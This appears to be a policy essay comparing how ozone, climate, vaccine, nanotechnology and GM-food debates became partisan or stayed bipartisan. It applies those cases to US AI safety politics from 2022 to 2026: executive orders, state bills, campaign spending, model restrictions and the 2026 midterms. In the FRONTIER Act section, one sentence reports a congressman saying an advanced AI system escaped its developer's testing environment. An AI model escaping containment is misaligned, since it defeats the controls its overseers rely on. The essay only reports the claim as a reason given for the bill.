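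Gore had also campaigned on ozone as a senator, so comparing the two issues helps test whether the messenger matters. President George H. W. Bush mocked him as "Ozone Man" in the 1992 election, but earlier that year Bush had brought forward the American deadline for ending CFC production to the end of 1995. A prominent Democrat whom Republicans disliked was therefore not enough to divide the parties when the remedy was cheap and industry had accepted it. The test is only partial because Gore was far less famous in 1992 than in 2006, and voters of the two parties disliked each other less then.

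A later vote involved roughly the same party, treaty and general subject, but different costs. Some substitutes for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the Montreal Protocol in 2016 to phase them down. American manufacturers already had replacements and wanted the amendment. The Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour, at a time when almost no Republican senator would vote for a general limit on carbon emissions.

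Costs and interests therefore seem to explain most of the difference between the two cases, including why the fight over climate change lasted and why Republicans took the sceptical side. Climate advocates probably made that split somewhat deeper, and perhaps quicker, though nobody can measure by how much. They could have chosen a different presenter for one film, but Democratic presidents and members of Congress were always going to speak for a climate bill, since passing one required it, and much of what Merkley and Stecula measured was politicians doing this routine work.

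### What AI would need to share with either case

The ozone case is a good guide to AI only if regulated companies can comply and still make money, preferably more than their competitors, and the United States would gain even if other countries did nothing. Climate change is a good guide only if the remedy would impose heavy costs on an industry tied to one party and other countries could benefit by not taking part.

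Whether AI looks more like the ozone layer or climate change depends on the policy. A rule that companies test their most powerful models before release looks more like the limits on CFCs. It would cover a small number of large firms, some of which already do such tests, and would cost little compared with what they spend on computing. Slowing AI development looks more like Kyoto. In 1997 the Senate objected that developing countries, including China, would be free to keep emitting, and in September 2026 Trump objected that a slowdown would give China an advantage. In the polls from that month, the parties were closer together on keeping AI under human control than on slowing it down, which fits this division.

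The benefits of AI rules are much harder to estimate than those of the Montreal Protocol. Economists could multiply a known cancer risk by the number of people exposed to more ultraviolet light. A similar calculation for AI would need the probability of a catastrophe, which experts disagree about enormously. AI also has no equivalent yet of the picture of the ozone hole. A serious accident could suddenly provide one, or people could interpret the accident in conflicting ways, as they do snowstorms in debates about climate change.

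AI has enthusiasts and sceptics in both parties, but that may not last. Environmental policy also had supporters in both parties in 1990, including Inhofe. The AI industry is divided too, with only some of its leaders calling for a slowdown. DuPont's change of position helped end the fight over CFCs because the company had substitutes to sell. But when many oil companies stopped attacking climate science after 1997, conservative activists were angry with them and carried on alone.

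Opinion on AI is also moving faster. About twenty years passed between global warming entering national politics and a 33-point partisan gap over whether it had begun, while a 13-point gap in concern about AI closed in two years. Republican voters heard about climate change mostly from Democrats, whereas Democratic voters hear a great deal about AI from a Republican president who champions it. If people react against the other party's leaders, as Merkley and Stecula believe, Trump's enthusiasm should be making Democrats more worried about AI, whatever safety advocates say to them.

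## Why some vaccines and technologies became divisive and others did not

The vaccines against hepatitis B and the human papillomavirus (HPV) make a closer comparison than climate change and the ozone layer. Both viruses spread through sex and can cause cancer, hepatitis B in the liver and HPV in the cervix. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended routine vaccination against both. In the 1990s, states across the country began requiring the hepatitis B vaccine for school enrollment, and few people objected. From 2006, legislators in dozens of states proposed the same requirement for the HPV vaccine, but nearly all of the proposals failed amid a national argument about teenage sex.

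### How the HPV vaccine reached the public

In *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, Kahan and Landrum (2017) blame the controversy over the HPV vaccine Gardasil on decisions by its maker, Merck. Merck asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a fast-track review, which is reserved for products that address a serious threat to health. HPV was known to pose such a threat only to women, through cervical cancer, so the FDA's 2006 approval covered only girls and women. Journalists then had a story about vaccinating 11- and 12-year-old girls against a sexually transmitted infection, and some wrote about a "promiscuity" vaccine.

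Merck also wanted states to quickly make the vaccine compulsory. It paid for lobbying by Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. It also donated to the campaign of Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who was popular with religious conservatives. In February 2007, Perry ordered Texas schools to require the vaccine for girls. Reporters uncovered Merck's donations, and the legislature overturned the order before anyone was vaccinated under it. Merck stopped lobbying.

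State legislatures usually let a health board decide which vaccines schools require, and the hepatitis B vaccine had followed this route. Lobbyists have little influence over these boards, so they have little reason to stir up publicity. Parents mostly heard about the vaccine from a paediatrician they had chosen.

Kahan and Landrum think the HPV vaccine probably wouldn't have become divisive if Merck had waited. The FDA approved it for boys in 2009 after an ordinary review, and groups on the religious right had promised not to oppose it if legislatures didn't make it compulsory. In 2015, Rhode Island administratively added it to the vaccines required for school. But Merck had a commercial reason to hurry, because GlaxoSmithKline was bringing out a rival vaccine.

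This account rests on cultural cognition, the tendency to judge evidence about a risk by whether it suits the values of one's social group. Most people cannot check the science on a vaccine, so they rely on people they trust to tell them what experts think. This normally works, because doctors with different values give much the same advice. It fails once people see a position on the vaccine as a sign of which group someone belongs to. They may then trust their doctor only if the doctor's advice matches their group's position.

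### Arguments from expected and unexpected people

*Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) tested the theory on 1,538 American adults in 2007. A questionnaire placed each person on two scales. One ran from hierarchical (favouring traditional roles and authority) to egalitarian (wanting fewer differences of status), and the other from individualist (wanting people to look after themselves) to communitarian (thinking society should look after its members). The researchers expected hierarchical individualists to see the most danger in vaccinating all girls against HPV, and egalitarian communitarians the least.

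Some participants gave their views without reading any arguments. Others read one argument for vaccinating all girls and one against, both from unnamed experts. The rest read the same arguments beside photographs of invented professors, whose book titles hinted at their values. One had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood*, and another *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. The table shows estimates of how risky people with moderately strong values thought vaccination was, on a scale from 1 to 4.

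| What participants read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments from unnamed experts | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Each side's argument from the professor readers would expect | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| The same professors with their arguments swapped | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Professors equally close to the reader's values on both sides | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

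The gap between the groups more than tripled after they read the same two arguments. It widened further when professors argued for the positions readers expected them to hold, and returned to its original size when professors argued for the opposite positions.

Kahan and colleagues would rather see people with varied values on both sides of a debate than recruit unexpected advocates, because people who suspect manipulation may become more suspicious of the argument. They cite Perry's order, where a conservative governor's support looked persuasive until the public learned of Merck's donations. Their figures suggest that varied advocates would help only modestly, since the gap with evenly matched professors (0.50) was barely smaller than the gap with unnamed experts (0.57). Varied advocates may keep messengers from making a division worse, but the arguments themselves can still divide people.

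The model behind the professor results explained only about 7% of the variation in answers, so people with the same values still differed a great deal. Values also aren't the same as party affiliation.

### What political coverage does

*The Content and Effect of Politicized Health Controversies* (Fowler and Gollust, 2015) combined a survey experiment with a measure of how political HPV vaccine news had been in each of the 50 states. In states where coverage had been more political, people were less supportive of requiring the vaccine and of state immunisation programmes in general. They also had less confidence in doctors and the government. But coverage may have become more political where opposition was already strong, so this comparison can't show which came first.

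The experiment is better evidence of cause, but its results were weaker. Among people who had probably not come across the controversy, reading about political conflict clearly reduced confidence in doctors, but the evidence that it reduced support for immunisation programmes was marginal. People who read about a purely medical dispute didn't become more distrustful, according to the researchers' summary for The Society Pages (2015).

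Political coverage can also outlast the dispute that caused it. Fowler and Gollust found that journalists kept mentioning the fight over the HPV vaccine after states had turned to milder measures, such as educating the public. In 2011, the Republican presidential candidate Michele Bachmann attacked Perry's order from four years earlier. *The Digital Distribution of Public Health News Surrounding the Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* reports that, in a sample of 200 articles about the vaccine, the share covering politics rose from 25% before her comments to 43% afterwards. The increase came from articles that people linked to on Twitter, and the share did not change significantly among articles on Google News.

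As in Atkinson's experiments on the school-funding bill, Fowler and Gollust measured a general loss of trust and support, not a widening gap between Republicans and Democrats.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

The hepatitis B and HPV vaccines also differed in ways besides how the public heard about them. Doctors now give the hepatitis B vaccine to infants, and the virus spreads from mother to baby and through blood as well as through sex, so parents can accept the vaccine without thinking about their child's future sex life. That is harder with a vaccine for girls approaching puberty. Gardasil, the HPV vaccine, also left out the strains that cause about 30% of HPV-related cervical cancers. Critics had reason to distrust its maker, Merck, which had withdrawn its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 over heart risks. The HPV debate also came about a decade later, when the parties were further apart.

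Even if Merck's decisions caused the controversy, comparing only two vaccines can't show which decision mattered most. A vaccine only for girls might have provoked a fight even without lobbying.

Kahan and Landrum deny that they are relying on hindsight. Public health experts warned at the time that Merck's campaign could draw the vaccine into politics, and Kahan and Landrum think there was still time to change course when the first experiments took place. But Kahan and colleagues began collecting answers two months after Perry's order, so some participants may already have heard about the fight.

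The fight over the HPV vaccine also did not divide fully along party lines. In Texas, a Republican governor issued the order and a Republican legislature overturned it. In New Mexico, legislators passed a requirement and a Democratic governor vetoed it. The case is therefore better evidence about how a health measure becomes politicised than about how it divides the parties.

### Nanotechnology and the hope for early information

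Balanced information may not protect people from a later split over AI, even if they form their opinions before politicians take sides. An experiment on nanotechnology, which builds materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, gives some reason to think so.

*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) reports a December 2006 survey which found that over 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Among those who knew more, 81% thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of everyone else. Some researchers had taken figures like these to mean that people would come to like the technology as they learned about it.

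To test that, Kahan and colleagues gave about 350 people two short paragraphs, one on benefits, such as stronger materials and better medical treatments, and one on risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. About 1,500 others read only a definition. Everyone then compared the benefits with the risks on a scale from 1 to 4, with higher numbers meaning greater benefits.

The average was almost the same with the information (2.65) as without it (2.66), because people with different values moved in opposite directions. Hierarchical individualists averaged 2.81 with the information and 2.65 without it, while egalitarian communitarians averaged 2.57 with it and 2.73 without it.

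People who already knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and the internet, which learning about nanotechnology can't explain. They seem to have been comfortable with risk and curious about technology to begin with. Kahan told Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that pollsters "have been confusing cause with effect."

The participants divided after reading the same balanced text, even though nobody had told them which side people like them were on, so early information about AI could start a division instead of preventing one. But the shifts were small, and the difference between Republicans and Democrats grew only from zero to 0.12 points, which could easily be chance. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), the journal version, calls its evidence for cultural cognition strong, but its evidence for a coming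 party split is much weaker.

A more carefully chosen message may not solve the problem. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes another experiment that varied which uses of nanotechnology people read about. Reading about consumer goods made the technology look better to individualists and riskier to people with egalitarian and communitarian values. Reading about pollution monitoring had the opposite effect. A message about businesses making money by cleaning up the environment, which the researchers hoped would appeal to everyone, didn't reduce the division. Describing nanotechnology as a defence against frightening dangers, such as biological weapons, tended to make the technology itself seem more dangerous.

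Kahan and Rejeski thought nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and genetically modified organisms, but five years later hardly anyone was arguing about it. *Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology* (Rose, 2015) reports that most of the public was still unfamiliar with it in a 2014 survey of 851 people, although companies were using it in more and more products. News coverage remained rare and dealt mostly with scientific progress.

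The failed forecast doesn't refute the experiment, which had people read about risks that few would have come across in ordinary life. In Zaller's model, a message changes no opinions if nobody receives it, however divisive it would have been. Braman had also told UPI (2007) that nothing in the team's findings made polarization inevitable. AI can't avoid division in the same way, because voters were already hearing about it constantly by 2026.

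### Genetically modified food and Covid-19 vaccines

Genetically modified food shows that a technology can be controversial without dividing the parties. In 2016, Pew Research Center found that 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought genetically modified food was worse for people's health than other food. That July, Congress passed a compromise law that required labels on such food and stopped states from setting their own labelling rules. The vote was 63 to 30 in the Senate and 306 to 117 in the House, with support from both parties. Whether federal law should override state law in this way, known as preemption, is now one of the most contested questions in AI policy.

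The poll is ten years old, and the parties may have changed their views since. Still, the result fits poorly with a theory that predicts egalitarians will distrust big companies' products and individualists will defend them. Values may have shaped people's opinions of the food without dividing them by party. One likely reason is that no national leader made the subject a party cause. Another is that both parties represented farmers and food companies as well as shoppers who distrusted them.

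Covid-19 vaccination quickly became divisive. Republicans and Democrats had broadly agreed on emergency measures in March 2020, and the first Trump administration's Operation Warp Speed helped develop the vaccines. According to an article in the health magazine POZ, conservative media then questioned whether the vaccines were safe or necessary. Trump did little to counter these doubts, and some of his supporters booed when he said he had been vaccinated. Once governments began to require vaccination, he opposed the requirements on grounds of personal liberty. The booing suggests that supporters don't always follow a leader's cue, even on an achievement he could claim as his own.

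Doubt later spread to vaccines that had caused little argument. KFF Health News reports that the share of children fully vaccinated on entering kindergarten fell to just over 92% in the 2024–25 school year, and to under 80% in Idaho. The hepatitis B vaccine also came under attack. A paper by the conservative Heritage Foundation (2025) quotes the investor Bill Ackman, who wrote that the vaccine "was created for prostitutes, intravenous drug users, and healthcare workers" and objected to giving it to newborns. The administrative route had kept the vaccine's connection with sex out of politics for decades, but not permanently.

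### Warnings before and corrections afterwards

*Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen and Druckman, 2015) tested, with 2,484 Americans, whether a well-timed reply could restore trust in scientists after political messages had damaged it. Half answered questions about fracking, which extracts oil and gas by breaking up rock, and half about carbon nanotubes, which can help turn sunlight into electricity.

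In Bolsen and Druckman's experiment, a control group read nothing, and everyone else read about a study in a leading scientific journal that gave a favourable account of the technology. Some of them also read that politics nearly always influences scientific work, that advocates pick their evidence, and that it was therefore unclear what to believe. This message didn't mention either party. Bolsen and Druckman call it politicisation, using the word in a narrower sense than open political contest.

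Before the politicised message, some participants read a warning that scientists agreed on the technology's benefits and that nobody should politicise the question. Others read nearly the same words after the message, as a correction. A final group also read the correction, but the researchers had told them at the start to be even-handed and to expect to justify their opinions.

| What participants read | Supported fracking | Supported carbon nanotubes |
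|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 22% |
| Scientific findings | 95% | 94% |
| Findings and politicised message | 4% | 17% |
| Warning, then findings and politicised message | 95% | 95% |
| Findings and politicised message, then correction | 20% | 32% |
| The same with correction, after a request to be even-handed | 85% | 76% |

By this measure, the warning cancelled the politicised message completely, while a correction alone restored support only to about the level among people who had read nothing. But the percentages count anyone above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, which hides some lasting damage. For carbon nanotubes, the findings alone lowered people's sense of threat by 2.40 points compared with the control group, but by only 1.08 points when the warning and the politicised message were added.

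The effects are also far larger than anyone should expect outside a survey. Most participants knew almost nothing about either technology and answered straight after reading. The politicised message mentioned disagreement about pollution but cited no competing study or other specific evidence against the findings. Bolsen and Druckman acknowledge that participants' ignorance accounts for much of the effect. They measured support for each technology, not the gap between Republicans and Democrats.

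Using the method for AI would require an expert consensus to defend. Experts disagree about the probability of a catastrophe, though they might agree on narrower claims about what models can do. An earlier study by Bolsen, Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook is more encouraging for people who warn about AI. It found that politicised messages reduced the influence of scientific findings in favour of a new technology but not of findings against one, possibly because people give more weight to bad news.

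A warning can also worsen the problem if it describes a conflict between social groups. In an experiment by the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group at Yale, some people read a message modelled on commentary that blamed vaccine doubts on hostility to science. They began to divide over childhood vaccines along the same lines as they did over climate change and legalising marijuana. Telling voters that one party is turning against AI safety could have a similar effect.

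### What the divisive cases had in common

| Case | What the public had to accept | Who visibly took sides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B vaccine, 1990s | A school requirement, usually set by health boards | Few people outside medicine | Little conflict for decades |
| HPV vaccine | A school requirement proposed in legislatures | Women's groups and religious conservatives | Political conflict, partly within parties |
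| Nanotechnology | Nothing that most people noticed | Almost nobody | Little public interest |
| Genetically modified food | New ingredients, and later labels | Campaigners and food companies | Long controversy, little party division |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Requirements from governments and employers | Party leaders and conservative media | Partisan split |

People had values that could have divided them in all of these cases, so such values can't explain why only some became divisive. Public attention can't explain it either, because genetically modified food got plenty of attention without becoming divisive. Compulsion alone can't explain it, since schools also required the hepatitis B vaccine, which did not become divisive.

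The two vaccines that caused the fiercest fights involved both a requirement on ordinary people and a public contest between groups those people already identified with. Macy's participants divided after seeing only a party's colour, so the contest may matter more than the requirement. But party leaders taking opposite sides doesn't explain a partisan split well, because it is part of the split. Who makes the decision is a more useful clue, because a health board can add a vaccine to a list without any politician gaining or losing.

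Five cases are too few to show why some technologies become divisive, especially when researchers chose most of them already knowing the outcome. In *Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge*, Kahan complains that scholars' fixation on controversies has held back the search for their causes. Many technologies never become divisive, and few researchers study why.

As with the Covid-19 vaccines, prominent politicians have taken opposite sides on AI, at least over whether to slow its development. But unlike vaccine mandates, most AI safety rules, such as testing requirements for advanced models, would not require parents, patients or workers to do anything. That makes the rules harder to attack as a threat to personal liberty.

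## What AI safety advocates did from 2022 to 2026 and how the parties responded

Some people in AI safety blame their own field for Republican hostility to regulating AI. They say advocates worked so closely with President Biden's administration that Trump's supporters came to see AI safety as a Democratic cause. Others say that Republicans would have rejected anything Biden adopted, or that advocates had little influence over either party. None of these accounts fully fits the events of 2022 to 2026, partly because Republicans changed their position more than once.

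### The Biden years

The AI safety field's first major spending on a congressional race supported a Democrat. In spring 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The super PAC spent over $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an AI governance researcher, in a Democratic House primary in Oregon. Flynn, who campaigned mostly on preventing pandemics, lost.

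Politicians in both parties took an interest in AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced models. Congress didn't act on the idea, and the first binding federal rules came from the White House.

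Under Biden's order of 30 October 2023, companies had to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and report the results of their safety tests. In December, Politico reported that people at RAND, a think tank, had helped draft the reporting rules. RAND had received over $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work. The rules were mild, since a company could report that its model seemed dangerous and release it anyway. The same order also dealt with racial discrimination, workers' rights and immigration, which the parties already fought about.

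Within five weeks, Trump promised to cancel the order on his first day back in office and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. In July 2024, Republicans added the repeal to their party platform, arguing that the order held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The complaint about innovation could have applied to the reporting rules, but neither statement mentioned catastrophic risk.

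Some of the most prominent opponents of California's SB 1047 were Democrats. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, proposed the bill in 2024 with the support of safety groups. It would have required companies that spent over $100 million training a model to adopt a safety plan, and let the state sue them if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed. Technology companies and investors lobbied hard against it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, also opposed it, while Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump that summer, supported it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it that September. A year later, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that focused on transparency.

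### Trump's return and the fight over state laws

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, in a document that cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also argued that when large companies ask for safety rules, governments should suspect them of trying to keep out competitors.

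The new administration kept more of Biden's policy than the speech suggested. It kept open the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's Commerce Department had set up to test models, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some advocates who met Republican congressional staff that year found them willing to discuss catastrophic risks but waiting to learn the administration's position.

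The next fight was over preemption. In May 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove the moratorium. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, 2026) described Congress as "essentially unanimous" in defeating it. That overstates the agreement, since the House had just passed the moratorium. Blackburn had also agreed a shorter version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Republican backer, before changing her mind. Cruz then voted to remove it himself, which suggests that many senators did so because they expected it to fail anyway.

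Still, Republican opposition was real, and seventeen Republican governors had written to Congress to defend their states' right to regulate AI. AI safety groups campaigned alongside the governors, child protection groups and musicians, so nobody can say how much the safety groups contributed to the result.

Relations between the White House and Anthropic, the AI company most closely associated with safety advocates, got worse that autumn. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused the company of spreading fear to win regulation that suited it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) that he strongly agreed with Vance's recent comments on AI, particularly about making the most of uses that help people. This attempt at reconciliation didn't prevent the dispute four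 months later over military and surveillance uses of Anthropic's models.

After failing to get Congress to preempt state AI laws, Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling his administration to sue states over those laws and withhold some federal funds from them. A president can't cancel a state law, and the lawsuits could fail, so Sacks's allies still needed Congress, although Sanders and Schneier wrote that the order "neutered" the states. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, compared the order to a cheque that Sacks had written and that supporters of fast AI development now had to cash. The White House tried again in March 2026 with a national policy framework, which Vandenbroeck, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, described as focused on preempting state regulation.

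### Two networks of campaign money

Technology investors, meanwhile, launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, in August 2025 to support light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. In February 2026, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) put the network's planned spending for the year at $125 million.

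Supporters of stronger safeguards answered with Public First, a network that also has one super PAC for each party. Its advocacy arm, Public First Action, opposes preemption unless Congress passes a strong federal standard (Axios, *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight*, 2026). Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to the group on 12 February and said that its policies "aren't partisan". The network planned to support 30 to 50 candidates from both parties, and its first advertisements backed Republicans, including Blackburn (Wilkins, *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations*, CNBC, 2026).

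Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million gift to the group in July and specified that the group could not use either gift to influence any candidate's election. That restriction matters less if Anthropic's money allows the group to spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

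Both networks had an arm for each party, but they concentrated on one Democratic primary. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that two Democratic state legislators who had written AI safety bills, Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York, announced House campaigns in the same week of October 2025. Many of Leading the Future's backers already despised Wiener for his two bills, according to Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch*, but the networks' biggest fight was over Bores. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on Bores. Stan gives a slightly higher total for spending on Bores, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First in his favour.

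Bores, whom the industry's network had opposed, lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In *The Flood*, Leicht says he thinks the more lasting effect was on politicians watching from elsewhere. He writes that the two networks turned every race they entered into one about AI, so candidates avoided the subject and congressional leaders encouraged members not to take a position. In an August interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he said many policymakers in both parties were "still hiding". Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

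### Data centres and the Democratic left

Some Democrats had already found an easier way to campaign on AI, although the party had no settled strategy on it. Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia in November 2025 after promising to make data centres "pay their fair share" for electricity, as GZERO Media recounted. A month later, Bernie Sanders went further and called for a national moratorium on building data centres. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez then proposed legislation to halt construction until Congress passed safeguards.

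The idea appealed to Democrats with no background in AI safety. Nathan Sage, a mechanic and Marine veteran whom Sanders supported for the Senate nomination in Iowa, quickly endorsed it. In a news report reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), Sage said voters had told him about lost jobs and young people talking to AI instead of other people. He called AI "another ploy for billionaires" to take money from the working class.

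A halt to data centre construction would slow AI development, which some safety advocates want. But Sage defined the problem as inequality, which the parties have disagreed about for generations. Many Republican voters also oppose data centres near their homes, so the policy could have drawn support from both parties if its best-known sponsors had not been two of the most left-wing members of Congress.

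### The White House starts restricting models

By spring 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company released the model only to selected organisations so that they could fix the flaws before attackers found them. By May, the White House was considering government tests of advanced models, though the administration had shown little interest in the idea a year earlier.

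Trump signed an order on AI safety and cybersecurity around the start of June. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

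Leicht called the result "a licensing regime by executive fiat", harsh at times and permissive when politicians lost interest. The administration had quarrelled with Anthropic for months, so its action against that company is weak evidence that it had become worried about safety. Its request to OpenAI is better evidence, because OpenAI was on good terms with the White House and OpenAI's president was financing the campaign for light regulation.

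The restrictions also went further than Biden's order, which had never stopped a company from releasing a model. Republicans who had called reporting rules a threat to innovation now served in an administration that could keep a product off the market. In September, Trump still argued against slowing AI down, so he had accepted some control over individual models but not limits on the pace of development.

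### A bill with sponsors from both parties

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. They wanted comments before formally introducing it (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The 269-page draft would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies and frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Trahan described it as a way to protect workers and hold powerful systems accountable "without smothering American innovation" (Roll Call, 2026).

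Opposition to the draft didn't strictly follow party lines. House Democrats rejected it within hours, despite Trahan's sponsorship. The White House was sceptical of any bill with strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described the draft as the best chance yet of significant federal action, and reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it.

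Several prominent safety groups opposed the draft too. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to civil rights violations and school shootings. Leicht, who liked the draft, complains that the advertisements left out what it would do for safety. He says the groups opposed it because they expected to get a better deal later, as public concern grew, and because they had allied with unions and child safety groups that would never trade state laws for narrow rules on advanced AI. Leicht doubts that the draft would have passed even without their opposition, but worries that other politicians will now hesitate to propose a compromise.

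On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It would require the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The sponsors gave different reasons for supporting it. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed out that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, emphasised that start-ups would be exempt. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and the bill only a first step.

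Americans for Responsible Innovation was less hostile this time. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it credited the sponsors with fixing some of the draft's problems but objected that states would lose their powers immediately, while the system of private auditors would take years to set up. It also objected that the bill dropped the three-year limit on preemption, making the states' loss permanent, and let companies decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model, although the government could later halt it. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, considered the bill the most promising so far because the auditors could update their standards as the technology changed.

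The FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties but hadn't reached a vote by September, when it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) counted 11 other AI-related measures or packages that committees had approved, none of which had reached the House floor. The day before that count, Rep. Lori Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately, which Trahan's office announced in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

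### The 2026 midterms

Democrats stopped avoiding AI as the election approached, but mostly campaigned on electricity prices and the influence of rich companies. In *The AI Election* (2026), the campaign group Tech Oversight counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic advertisements attacked technology companies or promised to hold them to account, compared with just two advertisements mentioning "Big Tech" between 2020 and 2024. The group wants Democrats to campaign this way, but an increase that large is hard to dismiss. Warnings about AI's dangers appeared less often than complaints about data centres and corruption. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reported that in the last week of the campaign, Democrats put another $4 million into testing whether anxiety about AI would work against Republicans in four competitive House seats.

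Democrats won the House and the Senate on 3 November. By the next morning, the Associated Press had counted at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats that had changed hands (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in important races. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that AI didn't decide most people's votes outside some local contests. Hashim's view fits the size of the victory better, since Democrats won in many places where AI was a minor issue, and voters almost everywhere were unhappy with Trump and the cost of living.

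Defeated candidates' records are a poor guide to how much AI mattered in the midterms. Before the election, Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic), using their votes and public statements. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were rated as enthusiasts. That figure means little without the share of enthusiasts among the Republicans who kept their seats. Only two of the five Republican senators who lost were rated as enthusiasts.

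The ratings are more useful for comparing the parties. Newsweek found that Republicans and Democrats in Congress had similar average scores on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. On data centres, the Republican average was 3.64 and the Democratic average was 1.97. Averages can hide divisions within a party, and rating a politician's statements involves judgement. If the scores are roughly right, members of Congress divided by party over data centres before they divided over AI safety or regulation.

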